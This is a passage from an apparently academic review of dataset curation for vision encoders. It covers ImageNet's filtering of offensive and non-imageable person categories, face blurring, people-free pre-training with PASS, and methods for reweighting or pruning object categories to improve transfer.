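For the first step, twelve graduate students from the team's department, who came from four countries, read the names and definitions and marked each category as offensive, sensitive or safe. Slurs and profanity counted as offensive. Sensitive categories, such as "orphan", "separatist" and "Zen Buddhist", could cause offence if applied wrongly.

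The instructions favoured removing categories. Every entry on the students' sheets started as "offensive", and students were told to mark a category as offensive or sensitive if they could think of any reason not to include it. They also had to read the definitions, because a word like "lightweight" has both a safe meaning (a wrestler) and an unsafe one (a person of little significance).

In its 2019 announcement, the team counted 2,394 safe and sensitive categories combined. The other 438 were offensive in themselves, so 1,155 of the 1,593 removals were for sensitivity. Most removals therefore depended on the students' judgement of how a label might hurt someone. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that such judgements are subjective and change over time, and they planned to let website users report more categories.

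The students judged only the categories' names, so a category with a harmless name could still contain harmful pictures. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) looked at the pictures in the categories judged safe. They found graphic scenes of childbirth under "birth", many pornographic pictures under "model", and people photographed asleep on trains, apparently unaware, under "sleeper". They objected that the team had never said for whom these categories were safe.

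### Imageability

The second filter used imageability, which psychologists who study language define as "the ease with which the word arouses imagery". Workers on Mechanical Turk rated how easily they could form a mental image of each category, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy), and the team averaged their ratings to score the category. To detect careless workers, the team included 20 categories with obvious answers, such as "skier" (5) and "agnostic" (1). The team stopped collecting ratings for a category once the three newest were within one standard deviation of the average of the earlier ones. Each category needed 8.8 ratings on average.

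The median score was 2.60. The team kept categories that scored at least 4, including "rock star" (4.86) and "cashier" (4.20), and filtered out "bookworm" (3.77), "job candidate" (2.64) and "hobbyist" (1.20). The team chose this threshold after looking at the results and left other researchers free to change it.

This filter exists because even a category without a typical appearance ends up with pictures. A search for "Bahamian" mostly returned people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. The workers who checked ImageNet's pictures also agreed most readily on the distinctive ones, so a network trained on these pictures would learn a stereotype.

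But a word that easily brings an image to mind may still name something that nobody can recognise in a photograph. "Daughter" scored 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, perhaps because the workers thought of their own relatives, but a photograph of a woman does not show whether she has siblings. "Beekeeper" scored 4.6, and its pictures mostly show people with bees, because a search engine would rarely return pictures of beekeepers away from their work. Unfamiliar words also scored low. "Cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36.

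Yang and colleagues reported these failures themselves. They used the psychological definition because it was well established and came with a tested procedure. Luccioni and Crawford consider it the wrong concept, since labels such as "stranger" and "friend" describe relationships that a picture can't show. The filter did remove many categories that nobody can see, including "vegetarian" and "policyholder". But it would have been better to ask workers directly whether they could recognise a daughter or a beekeeper in a photograph.

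The team also tested whether imageable categories are easier for a network to recognise. High accuracy on less imageable categories could be a sign that their pictures show an easily learned stereotype. The researchers trained a ResNet-34 from random weights on 143 safe categories with at least 1,000 pictures each, using 700 pictures per category. It correctly classified 63.8% of the test pictures in categories that scored 4 or more for imageability, and 53.0% in the other categories.

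Across the 143 categories, the correlation between imageability and accuracy was 0.23, so imageability accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. "Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, scored 2.5 for imageability, yet the network was right 89% of the time because many of the pictures show old artefacts instead of people. "Bridegroom" scored 5.0, but accuracy was 40%, mainly because full ImageNet has two bridegroom categories with slightly different definitions. Accuracy depends on search results and on which other categories are in the list, so this test cannot show whether 4 was a sensible threshold.

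### Gender, skin colour and age in the remaining categories

Of the 158 categories that passed both filters, 139 had at least 100 pictures. The team drew 100 at random from each (13,900 in all) and asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge the gender, skin colour and age of the people in them. The workers could choose male, female or unsure for gender; light, medium or dark for skin colour; and one of four age groups.

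Workers first identified the people who fitted the category, then ticked every group that applied. A picture of two people could therefore be labelled with two skin colours. The team checked each worker on pictures it had already labelled, dividing the number of labels both had chosen by the number either had chosen. If a picture showed a dark-skinned woman and a light-skinned girl, the correct labels were dark, light, female, adult and child. A worker who took the girl for an adult would miss "child" and score 4/5. The team discarded all answers from workers who averaged below 0.5.

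On average, 6.2% of a category's pictures were labeled "dark". The highest shares were in categories that fit stereotypes, such as "rapper" (66.4%) and "basketball player" (34.5%). The exception was "first lady" (51.9%), because most of its pictures show Michelle Obama. Women were also under-represented overall.

With only 100 pictures per category, each category's share is a rough estimate. If the true share were 6%, a random sample could easily give a figure from 2% to 10%. The average over all 139 categories is much more reliable, though it still depends on workers' impressions of strangers.

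### How the balancing tool would work

Yang and colleagues decided not to publish these labels, because a wrong guess about gender, skin colour or age could distress the person in the photograph. They proposed a web tool that would use the labels privately. A user would choose a category, one attribute and a target mix, and the tool would delete pictures from the over-represented groups until the remaining pictures matched the target.

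They left the choice of target to the user because the right target depends on the purpose. Equal numbers of men and women might suit a network that should make equally few mistakes on both. Census proportions might be better for another project.

Deleting pictures could reveal the private labels. If a category consisted mostly of women, a user who compared the full and balanced versions could infer that any missing picture was labeled "female". To make that inference less certain, the tool would also withhold 10% of the smallest group. It would refuse requests for a single group, such as women only, and require at least ten pictures in every group requested.

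Suppose the smallest group has m pictures and its target share is t. If the other groups are large enough, the balanced set contains about

N = 0.9m / t

pictures. Take a category of 1,000 pictures, each showing one person, in which 62 people have dark skin. Withholding 10% of the 62 leaves 55.8, or 55 whole pictures. Equal numbers of light, medium and dark skin then means 55 of each, for a total of 165, and the tool discards the other 835. A target of 20% dark skin would keep about 275.

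Balancing two attributes at once would leave even fewer pictures. Three skin color groups and two genders make six combinations. If 20 of the 62 dark-skinned people were women, the tool could keep 18 pictures of each combination, or 108 in total. If only nine were women, it would reject the request. Yang and colleagues limited the tool to one attribute at a time for this reason and because very small groups would make it easier to guess a person's labels.

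They estimated that the tool could balance 131 categories equally by gender, 117 by skin colour and 81 by age across the three adult groups. They acknowledged that keeping the labels private prevented outside researchers from using them to compare a network's error rates for different groups.

The balanced dataset would also be small. If dark-skinned people made up 6.2% of every category, which is the average, balancing all 133,697 remaining pictures by skin colour would leave roughly 22,000, less than 2% of the size of ImageNet-1k. This estimate is rough because the share varies widely between categories and some pictures show several people, but it suggests that the balanced pictures could at most supplement ImageNet for pre-training.

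### What changed in the public dataset

The filtered version of full ImageNet came out in early 2021. ImageNet (2021) gave the number of removed categories as 2,702, but the contents of the release suggest 2,674. Luccioni and Crawford counted 19,167 categories, down from 21,841, and Hugging Face, which distributes a copy, gives the same figures. The difference of 2,674 equals the total removed in the two filtering steps (1,593 + 1,081) and leaves 158 categories of people.

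The team does not seem to have released the balancing tool. In 2019 it was still building the tool and had labelled only 13,900 pictures, about a tenth of those left after filtering. ImageNet's 2021 announcement does not mention the tool, and in August 2026 Yang and colleagues' project page offered the paper but no way to balance a category.

The filtered release still contains some pictures the team meant to remove. Many ImageNet pictures belong to more than one category, and Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 pictures from deleted categories that remained under another label. Some former "cover girl" pictures are now under "G-string".

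Few developers had switched to the new version. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 models in timm, a widely used library of vision models, that had been pre-trained on some version of full ImageNet. Only one used the 2021 release, although 20 were trained after it came out. Another 24 used the original 2011 version, and 38 used Google's or Microsoft's own copies. Other datasets based on WordNet can contain the same categories. Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of the 1,593 offensive or sensitive categories in Tencent ML Images, which DeVries and colleagues' ResNet-101 was trained on.

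The filtering did not affect standard ResNet weights. All three categories of people in ImageNet-1k passed both steps, with imageability scores of 5.0 for "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" and 4.6 for "ballplayer". The release left ImageNet-1k's 1,000 categories unchanged, so a ResNet-50 trained on them in 2022 used the same pictures as one trained in 2015.

Yang and colleagues did not test transfer, and nobody appears to have published a study of an encoder trained on the balanced pictures and adapted to another task. Outside researchers would have struggled to run one without the labels or the tool. It is therefore unknown whether balancing these categories would make an encoder less biased, or whether losing pictures would make its features worse.

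### Blurring faces in ImageNet-1k

Two other interventions do affect the pictures used to train common encoders, and researchers have measured how well the resulting features transfer. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) aimed to protect the privacy of anyone pictured in ImageNet-1k, whatever the picture's label. Several of them had also filtered the people categories.

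They first ran Amazon's face detector on all 1,431,093 pictures, then had Mechanical Turk workers correct the results. The detector often mistook gorilla and dog faces for human ones. In 20 categories chosen as difficult, the workers cut false detections from 5.5 to 1.25 per 50 pictures and missed faces from 2.15 to 0.95.

The final count was 562,626 faces in 243,198 pictures, or 17% of the dataset. Prabhu and Birhane had automatically detected people in only 83,436 pictures. Their count left out the 100,000 test pictures, but that explains little of the gap, so their method probably missed many faces. The share of pictures with faces ranged from 97.5% for "bridegroom" to 0.1% for "rock beauty", a fish. It was 59% for clothing as a whole.

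The researchers made one version of the dataset with blurred faces and another with grey boxes over the faces. They trained 15 kinds of network three times each on both versions, and tested every network on pictures altered in the same way as its training pictures. Blurring lowered average accuracy from 70.0% to 69.4%, and grey boxes lowered it to 69.1%. Accuracy fell much more for objects that people hold or wear near the face. For "mask" and "harmonica", the share of pictures with the right label among the top five predictions fell by almost 9 percentage points.

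Accuracy also changed for some categories that rarely include people. It fell from 50.8% to 38.0% for Eskimo dogs and rose from 46.3% to 63.2% for Siberian huskies. The two look so alike that the choice between them is almost arbitrary, and the networks trained on blurred pictures happened to predict "husky" more often. The difference nearly disappeared when the researchers counted a prediction as correct if the right label was among the network's top five.

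To test transfer, they fine-tuned the networks on four new tasks. A ResNet-18 scored 96.1% on CIFAR-10 and 55.0% on SUN scenes, whether it was pretrained on original or blurred pictures. For object detection on PASCAL VOC, a ResNet-50 reached an mAP of 79.4 with the original pictures and 79.3 with the blurred ones. Its average precision for people was 84.4 with the originals and 84.8 with the blurred pictures.

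The results for faces are less clear. The researchers fine-tuned eight kinds of network on 5,000 CelebA portraits to recognise attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses. AlexNet scored 55.5 when pre-trained on the original pictures and 50.7 when pre-trained on blurred ones, while ResNet-50's score rose from 42.8 to 50.9. The average over all eight was almost the same (53.1 with original pictures and 53.6 with blurred ones), but the differences were so large and inconsistent that the test could easily miss a moderate loss or gain.

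Yang and colleagues suggest that the networks learned only simple, general features from ImageNet and picked up what they needed about faces during fine-tuning. Freezing the encoders would have tested this explanation, but they fine-tuned them in all four tasks. They also did not measure social bias. Hair, clothing and bodies remain visible when faces are blurred, so a network can still link them with gender. Blurring does not guarantee privacy, since a person's clothes or a reverse image search may still reveal who they are.

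In 2021, ImageNet's creators planned to replace the original ImageNet-1k with a version with blurred faces, according to VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact*. Three years later, Luccioni and Crawford found that the ImageNet website still offered both versions.

### Pre-training without people

*PASS* (Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2021) excluded people altogether. The researchers started with 100 million Flickr pictures and kept those whose licence allows reuse with credit to the photographer. Software discarded damaged files and pictures in which it detected people, leaving about 6 million. The researchers then took at most 80 pictures from each photographer so that a few prolific ones would not dominate. Paid annotators looked for people or personal details, such as number plates, that the software had missed, and flagged about 2% of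 the pictures for removal. The finished dataset has about 1.4 million pictures and no labels.

This design addresses an objection that Prabhu and Birhane had raised against other datasets of freely licensed photographs. A photographer's licence covers copyright but does not mean that the people in the picture have given their consent. Pictures without people require hardly any such consent.

Asano and colleagues pre-trained ResNet-50s on PASS with MoCo-v2, a method that needs no labels. For comparison, they also pre-trained on ImageNet-1k and on a version of it without people, with and without labels. The table gives accuracy for scenes and plants, and average precision for finding people and mapping the surface of their bodies.

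| Pre-training | Scenes, frozen | Plants, frozen | Finding people, fine-tuned | Mapping bodies, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, labels | 51.5 | 44.0 | 54.9 | 64.4 |
| ImageNet-1k without people, labels | 40.0 | 43.8 | 54.6 | 64.2 |
| ImageNet-1k, no labels | 50.1 | 42.3 | 55.5 | 65.0 |
| ImageNet-1k without people, no labels | 50.6 | 42.5 | 55.4 | 64.8 |
| PASS, no labels | 52.8 | 46.5 | 55.5 | 64.9 |

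After fine-tuning, an encoder pre-trained on images without people detected people about as well as one pre-trained on images with many. With frozen features, pre-training on PASS gave better results than pre-training on ImageNet-1k for scenes and plants. It gave worse results for CIFAR-10 (81.0%, against 91.6% for ImageNet-1k without labels), probably because ImageNet contains every kind of object in CIFAR-10.

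Asano and colleagues conclude that leaving people out of pre-training has almost no effect on later tasks, but their results include an exception. When the encoder was pre-trained with labels and then frozen, removing people from ImageNet-1k lowered its accuracy on scenes from 51.5% to 40.0%. In a test with only four training images per scene, accuracy fell from 27.0% to 22.9%. Standard ResNet weights also come from training with labels, so this exception matters to anyone who wants to remove people from ImageNet-1k and retrain in the usual way.

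A likely cause is the loss of pictures, since the version without people was at least a sixth smaller. The loss was also very uneven. Yang and colleagues found faces in more than half the pictures of 106 categories, so many categories of clothing and musical instruments must have shrunk severely. Training without labels does not depend on categories, which may be why it was less affected.

A further experiment avoided this problem by keeping the number of pictures about the same. The researchers built a second version of PASS without filtering out people, who appeared in 57% of its pictures. With frozen features, this version scored 53.5% on scenes, compared with 52.8% for PASS, and 45.3% on plants, compared with 46.5%. Most of the other differences were also under two percentage points, and neither version was consistently better. This is the best evidence that an encoder trained without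 labels doesn't need pictures of people.

Asano and colleagues did not test whether PASS makes adapted models less biased, and they warn that the dataset still has biases, including its geographic skew. An encoder trained on PASS cannot have learned gender associations from pictures of people, but it could still learn them from the target data, as Ranjit's ResNet-50 did.

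## Choosing and reweighting object categories for transfer

Choosing which object categories to pre-train on can affect transfer more than removing people or faces did, at least when an engineer knows the target task before pre-training. The engineer can then give more weight to relevant categories, keep only those that resemble the target, or remove those that hurt performance on it. Each method produces an encoder for one task. Improving the mix of categories for an encoder that thousands of people will reuse is a separate problem, because a category that hurts one task may help another.

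### Matching the target's proportions

Ngiam, Peng and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Adaptive Transfer Learning with Specialist Models*, gave each source category a weight that depends on how common it is in the target dataset. If P_s(y) is the share of source images in category y, and P_t(y) is the share of target images that belong to it, the weight is

weight(y) = P_t(y) / P_s(y)

If a source dataset has 900 pictures of dogs and 100 of cars, and the target dataset is 20% dogs and 80% cars, each dog picture gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22, and each car picture gets 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. The dogs then count as 200 pictures and the cars as 800, which matches the target. The weighting adds no variety, because there are still only 100 different car pictures.

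The formula comes from rewriting the average loss L on the target as a sum over the source, where x is an image:

Σ P_t(x, y) L = Σ P_s(x, y) · [P_t(y) P_t(x|y)] / [P_s(y) P_s(x|y)] · L

If pictures of bulldogs look much the same in both datasets, P_t(x|y) and P_s(x|y) cancel, and only the weight remains. This assumption fails when the pictures within a category are skewed. For example, a target dataset of European jays would raise the weight of ImageNet's "jay" category, although most pictures in that category show the American blue jay.

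The target dataset rarely uses the same categories as the source. To estimate P_t(y), Ngiam and colleagues took a classifier trained on the whole source dataset, ran it on the target images, and averaged the probabilities it gave to each source category. This requires no target labels, but the classifier's mistakes affect the estimate. If the target images included the Hyderabad bridegrooms that an ImageNet classifier mistook for chain mail, the method would give extra weight to source images of chain mail.

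The researchers applied the method to ImageNet-1k and to JFT, a Google collection of 300 million images in 18,291 categories. They first removed near-copies of the target images from JFT. They then drew 80 million images from JFT or 2 million from ImageNet-1k at random, with repeats, in proportion to the weights, instead of multiplying the loss by the weights. The table gives the accuracy of Inception v3 networks after full fine-tuning.

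| Pre-training images | Birds | Pets | Cars | Aircraft | Food | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of JFT | 74.2 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 88.2 | 88.6 | 97.6 |
| JFT, weighted for the target | 81.7 | 97.1 | 95.7 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 98.3 |
| All of ImageNet-1k | 77.2 | 93.3 | 91.5 | 88.8 | 88.7 | 97.4 |
| ImageNet-1k, weighted for the target | 76.6 | 94.1 | 92.1 | 87.8 | 88.9 | 97.7 |

Weighting JFT improved accuracy on all six tasks, by up to 7.5 points. Weighting ImageNet-1k changed accuracy by at most one point in either direction. With a much larger network, AmoebaNet-B, weighting ImageNet-1k helped only on pets and lowered accuracy on four of the other tasks. Ngiam and colleagues attribute the difference to how detailed the labels are. JFT has fine-grained categories for aircraft, while ImageNet-1k has only broad ones such as "airliner" and "airship", so giving airliners more weight still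 provides no labels that distinguish one Boeing model from another.

The gains from weighting JFT may partly reflect how long the networks trained. Every Inception network processed about 2 billion images, or roughly 7 passes through all of JFT but 26 through a weighted sample of 80 million. The weighted samples therefore gave networks far more passes through the relevant images, and longer training on all of JFT might have narrowed the gap. Limited network size does not seem to explain the gains fully, since AmoebaNet-B, with over 550 million parameters, did better with weighted JFT than with all of JFT on five tasks and equally well on CIFAR-10.

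Ngiam and colleagues also checked whether the exact weights matter or only the choice of categories. For the pets task, they kept the 4,000 JFT categories with the highest weights and drew 80 million images in three ways. Accuracy was 97.1% with the calculated weights, 95.3% with equal weights, and 84.9% when they swapped the highest weights with the lowest.

Pre-training on a badly matched source can be worse than not pre-training at all. Networks pre-trained only on JFT's 28 million car pictures reached 82.1% on aircraft, compared with 88.3% for networks trained from random weights. Hardly any of the car pictures resembled the aircraft images, which fits the finding by Mensink and colleagues that a good source needs to include images like the target's.

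### Selecting similar categories

*Large Scale Fine-Grained Categorization and Domain-Specific Transfer Learning* (2018) selects source categories by how similar they look to the target, without weighting them. It measures similarity with the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one pile of earth into another. Here the piles are sets of images, and the distance between two categories depends on their features. If f_ij is the share of images moved from source category i to target category j, and d_ij is the distance between those categories, then

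d(S, T) = Σ f_ij d_ij / Σ f_ij

for the plan of moves that makes the total as small as possible.

Suppose a single number describes each category. Half the source images are at 0 and half at 40, while half the target images are at 2 and half at 8. The plan with the shortest average distance moves the images at 0 to 2 and the images at 40 to 8. These distances are 2 and 32, so the average is 17. If the engineer deletes the category at 40, all the remaining source images are at 0. Half of them move to 2 and half to 8, so the average falls to 5.

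The deletion makes the source look much better by earth mover's distance, even though it adds nothing that resembles the target. The measure that worked best for Mensink and colleagues, the distance from each target image to its nearest source image, would stay at 5. Earth mover's distance therefore penalises surplus images that may be harmless. It also ignores the size of the source dataset. The 2018 paper justifies this by noting that transfer accuracy grows only logarithmically with the number of images, so adding images to a dataset as large as ImageNet helps little.

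The result also depends on which encoder supplies the features. According to *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* (2020), the original scores came from a ResNet-101 trained on JFT. JFT is not public, so the 2020 paper used a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet instead. If that encoder gives two different things similar features, the method will treat them as similar.

*Domain Adaptive Transfer Learning on Visual Attention Aware Data Augmentation* (2020) uses the score to compare large source datasets with six fine-grained target datasets, then scores individual categories and keeps the k most similar. Ngiam and colleagues compared their weighting with the published result for earth mover's selection on a dataset of flowers. Both reached 97.7%, against 97.1% for all of ImageNet-1k, but the earth mover's selection drew on both ImageNet and iNaturalist, while the weighting used only ImageNet.

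### Measuring the influence of each category

Choosing categories by visual similarity relies on a guess about which ones will help. *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) estimated the effect of each ImageNet-1k category by training networks with and without it.

Jain and colleagues expected the obvious method, removing one category and retraining, to reveal little because ImageNet-1k has so many similar categories. Without beagles, a network can still learn about fur and ears from more than a hundred other dog breeds. Any small effect would be hard to distinguish from the random variation between training runs.

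Instead, they trained 7,540 ResNet-18 networks, each on 500 categories drawn at random. They froze each encoder, trained a new output layer on the target dataset, and recorded f(t; S), the probability that a network trained on the set of categories S gave to the correct label of target image t. The influence of category C on that image is

Infl(C → t) = (mean of f(t; S) when S includes C) − (mean of f(t; S) when S excludes C)

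For example, if the networks trained with "sorrel horse" assign an average probability of 0.55 to the correct label of a dog photograph, and those trained without it assign 0.60, the category's influence on that photograph is −0.05. The other categories are about equally common in the two groups of networks, so their effects largely cancel out. The category's influence on the task is its average influence over all the target images.

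A random half of ImageNet-1k nearly always contains about 45 to 75 of the 118 dog categories, so a breed's influence is the effect of adding it to dozens of others and doesn't show what would happen without any dogs. Jain and colleagues suggest that removing all the dogs might significantly change the features, but they report no test of this.

For CIFAR-10, whose categories include frogs and horses, the most helpful ImageNet categories included "tailed frog" and "sorrel horse", and the most harmful included "bookshop" and "jigsaw puzzle". Some categories influenced pictures of different things that shared a visual feature with them. "Starfish" most affected pictures with a similar shape, and "rapeseed" affected pictures with yellow-green colours.

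The researchers then removed the most harmful categories and trained new networks on the rest. For comparison, they also hand-picked categories, keeping only those directly related to a target category in WordNet. The table gives accuracy with frozen encoders, averaged over ten runs.

| Target dataset | All of ImageNet-1k | Harmful categories removed | Hand-picked categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 36.08 | 36.88 | – |
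| Birds | 38.42 | 39.19 | 26.74 |
| Caltech-101 | 86.69 | 87.03 | 82.28 |
| Caltech-256 | 74.97 | 75.24 | 67.42 |
| Cars | 39.55 | 40.59 | 21.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.16 | 83.64 | 75.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.37 | 61.46 | 55.21 |
| Flowers | 82.92 | 82.89 | – |
| Food | 56.19 | 56.85 | 39.36 |
| Pets | 83.41 | 87.59 | 87.16 |
| SUN scenes | 50.15 | 51.34 | – |

Removing harmful categories added 4.2 points on pets and 2.5 on CIFAR-10, but nothing on flowers and about a point or less on most other datasets. Hand-picking did worse than using all of ImageNet-1k on every dataset except pets. A network trained only on ImageNet-1k's ten car categories has few images and few distinctions to learn from. On pets, where ImageNet-1k covers most breeds, hand-picking did nearly as well as the 7,540 networks. Hand-picking from JFT also worked well for birds in Ngiam and colleagues' experiments, because JFT has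 403 bird categories with 5.4 million images.

The gains in the table are probably a little too high. Jain and colleagues tried removing different numbers of categories and reported the highest accuracy for each dataset. They don't describe using separate validation images to choose that number. If they chose it using the test images, part of each gain is luck. Luck would hardly matter for pets or CIFAR-10, where the gains are many times the variation between runs, but it could account for the gains of 0.3 points on the two Caltech datasets.

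Overlap between the source and target datasets is another concern. In a related analysis of individual images, Jain and colleagues found that the most helpful ImageNet pictures were often copies of CIFAR-10 test pictures. Part of the benefit of a category like "tailed frog" may therefore come from training on copies of test pictures.

Influence is also much less reliable for a single prediction than for a whole task. For each of 26 CIFAR-10 pictures, the researchers removed the category that most harmed its classification and trained 20 new networks. The networks classified the picture correctly more often in 61.5% of cases and less often in 34.6%.

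### Pruning at lower cost

In the conference version of their paper, Jain and colleagues (2023) report that the whole process takes just under 20 days on eight V100 graphics processors. An engineer can reuse the 7,540 source networks for every new target task. Training only 1,000 networks takes about two and a half days and still gives useful estimates. To save time, the researchers trained each network for only 16 passes through the images. A network trained this way on all 1,000 categories reaches only about 63% accuracy on ImageNet, so longer training might reduce the harm from irrelevant categories.

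Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity Drives Productivity*, replaced all these networks with one. They ran an ordinary ImageNet-1k classifier, a ResNet-18, on the target images and counted how many it assigned to each ImageNet category:

score(C) = number of target images that the classifier labels C

The method removes categories with low scores. For example, if the classifier labels 90 pictures of pets "beagle" and none "fire engine", the fire engine category is removed. The count is close to the estimate of P_t(y) by Ngiam and colleagues, except that it uses only the classifier's top prediction and then either keeps or drops each category. For pre-training without labels, the method sorts the source images into 2,000 clusters and then removes the clusters that few target images resemble.

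After pruning, the researchers trained a ResNet-101 on the remaining images. The table gives the largest share of ImageNet-1k they could remove without lowering accuracy on the target task. The random method removed individual images instead of whole categories.

| Target dataset | By score, frozen encoder | By score, fine-tuned | At random, frozen encoder | At random, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
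| Pets | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Cars | 65% | 75% | none | 10% |
| Food | 65% | 70% | none | 20% |
| SUN scenes | 65% | 70% | 15% | none |
| Flowers | 55% | 60% | 40% | 35% |
| Textures | 55% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Human actions | 45% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 40% | none | 15% |

Pruning 60% of the categories and training the ResNet-101 took 2.4 hours. Zhang and colleagues estimate over 500 hours for the method used by Jain and colleagues, which they wrongly describe as removing one category at a time. The estimate also leaves out the time saved by reusing the source networks for other tasks. Zhang and colleagues did not run the method, so it is unknown which of the two chooses better categories.

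The researchers judged each level of pruning by accuracy on the target's test images, so these percentages have the same weakness as the peaks found by Jain and colleagues. An engineer would need to set aside some labelled target images to find the right level. The safe level also depends on the architecture. A vision transformer scored 44.0% on SUN scenes with all of ImageNet-1k, 44.2% with a fifth of the categories removed and 42.8% with two-fifths removed.

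Pruning mainly saved time and improved the encoders only slightly. For instance, removing 40% of the categories raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.83% to 97.03% with full fine-tuning. None of the studies of these selection methods tested whether the adapted networks relied less on backgrounds, gender or other misleading cues.

### Categories for an encoder with many uses

Selecting categories for a specific task is of limited use to engineers who download an encoder that someone else trained. When Jain and colleagues used influences measured for CIFAR-10 to remove categories for other tasks, the results were better than with random removal but worse than with influences measured for each task itself. Zhang and colleagues could prune less of ImageNet-1k as they added more target tasks. An encoder for every possible task would need nearly all the categories.

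Another option is to choose categories by their importance to people. Johannes Mehrer and colleagues did this in 2021 with ecoset, a dataset of about 1.5 million images in 565 categories. They selected basic categories, such as "dog" instead of "beagle", by how often people use the word and how concrete the thing is. Networks trained on ecoset matched activity in higher visual areas of the human brain and people's similarity judgements better than networks trained on ImageNet-1k did.

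Features that match the brain better may not transfer better to X-rays or types of aircraft. Ecoset and ImageNet-1k also contain different photographs, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the choice of categories. The experiments with coarser labels suggest that ecoset's basic categories should be enough for finding common objects but would probably make an encoder worse at telling dog breeds apart.

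### Uneven numbers of images

Unlike ImageNet-1k, image collections from the web have a long-tailed distribution, in which a few object categories appear in many images and most appear in very few.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Classes Are Not Equal*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet-1k with deliberately uneven numbers of images per category. In the output layer, common categories had longer weight vectors, which tend to produce higher scores, so the network predicted those categories too often. When the researchers froze the encoder and retrained the output layer on a balanced selection of images, the vectors became more equal in length and accuracy on rare categories rose.

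This is encouraging for transfer because engineers discard the old output layer anyway. Earlier work that Cui and colleagues cite also found that balancing the images while training the encoder can damage its features. A dataset with uneven categories may therefore produce a better encoder if engineers wait to balance it until they train the output layer.

Uneven data may still harm the encoder itself. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues used DINO, a method that needs no labels, to pre-train networks on LAIONet, a set of 3.26 million web images whose captions match ImageNet categories. The number of images per category varies widely. These networks transferred notably worse to 11 of 12 target datasets than DINO networks pre-trained on ImageNet did.

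DINO compares each picture with 65,536 learned reference points, called prototypes, and Wen and colleagues suspected that too many of them were devoted to common categories. Using a random subset of 16,384 prototypes at each training step closed much of the gap. A network with only 16,384 prototypes in total did notably worse, so the improvement did not come from having fewer prototypes. LAIONet's pictures also vary more within each category than ImageNet's do, so the uneven number of pictures per category may not explain the whole drop in performance.

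CLIP seems less sensitive to uneven training data than networks trained with ordinary labels. Wen and colleagues measured the correlation between how common an ImageNet category is in the training data and how accurately a network recognises it. The correlation was weaker for CLIP, and it shrank as the training data grew.

Their main explanation is that CLIP matches each picture to the right caption within a small batch, so it compares the picture only with the categories in that batch. A batch of 1,024 ImageNet pictures contains only about 600 of the 1,000 categories. In ordinary training, every picture of a common category lowers the scores of all the rare ones. In CLIP's training, a rare category's score is lowered less often because the category is missing from many batches.

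To test this, Wen and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on about 449,000 ImageNet pictures, limiting the possible answers at each training step to a random subset of categories. This made the classifiers less likely to favour common categories, to about the same degree as CLIP networks trained on simple captions. Subsets of around 100 categories worked best. More descriptive captions made CLIP more accurate and less dependent on how common a category was.

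This robustness has limits. When the researchers cut some categories to a single picture, CLIP networks trained from scratch on the small dataset also failed to recognise them. The tests measured accuracy on ImageNet's own categories, so they are only indirect evidence about transfer to other tasks.

In some web datasets, the imbalance is reduced when the data are selected. For MetaCLIP, a family of CLIP models, images and captions were chosen to even out the concepts. The resulting datasets are more balanced across ImageNet's categories than other web collections, though Wen and colleagues still found them highly uneven. Balancing by concept favours no particular target, but comparisons between MetaCLIP and other finished models cannot isolate its effect on transfer.

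### Equal numbers, unequal accuracy

Training a network on the same number of images per category doesn't make it equally accurate on every category. Cui and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet-1k and divided its categories into three equal groups by how well a ResNet-50 recognised them. The ResNet-50's accuracy averaged 93.1% on the easiest group and 59.4% on the hardest. It recognised every ostrich in the validation set but only 16% of the images labelled "screen". A CLIP ResNet-50 scored 0% on its worst category.

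The hard categories were also the ones that the network wrongly gave to other pictures. When training has fully converged, the probabilities that a network gives to category k over all the training images add up to the number of images in that category, n_k:

Σ p_k(x) = n_k

Suppose there are 1,300 pictures of screens, and the network gives "screen" a total probability of 500 across pictures of other things. That leaves 800 for the actual pictures of screens, an average of about 62% each. The equation links the two kinds of error but doesn't explain why a category is hard.

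ImageNet's single labels partly explain the low accuracy on some categories. With the ReaL labels, which allow several answers per image, the worst category's accuracy rose from 16% to 45%. Hard categories also contain more varied pictures. The "velvet" category includes bags, clothes for people and clothes for pets, while pictures of ostriches look much alike. Cui and colleagues describe this as an imbalance of diversity, which can't be detected by counting images.

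This problem lies in the encoder, unlike the one with long-tailed data. The researchers replaced the output layer with a vote among the 20 training images with the most similar features, and the gaps between categories remained. An engineer who downloads the encoder therefore gets features that work much better for some categories than for others.

Reweighting the training images raised the ResNet-50's accuracy by 2.0 points on hard categories, lowered it by 1.4 points on easy ones, and slightly lowered overall accuracy. Part of this shift may be regression to the mean, because Cui and colleagues had sorted the categories by the original network's accuracy. A category that did unusually badly by chance would tend to improve in any new network.

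Changing the pictures during training worked better. Combining random distortions with blends of two pictures raised a vision transformer's accuracy by 4.7 points on hard categories and 1.4 points on easy ones.

An uneven encoder matters for transfer if it lowers accuracy on the target task's weakest categories. Cui and colleagues trained ResNets of three sizes on five fine-grained datasets, from random weights and from ImageNet weights. The table gives the ResNet-50's accuracy on the worst category of each dataset.

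| Target dataset | From random weights | From ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 16.0 | 56.0 |
| Cars | 31.0 | 40.0 |
| Flowers | 4.7 | 50.0 |
| Food | 55.2 | 48.4 |
| Aircraft | 9.0 | 39.3 |

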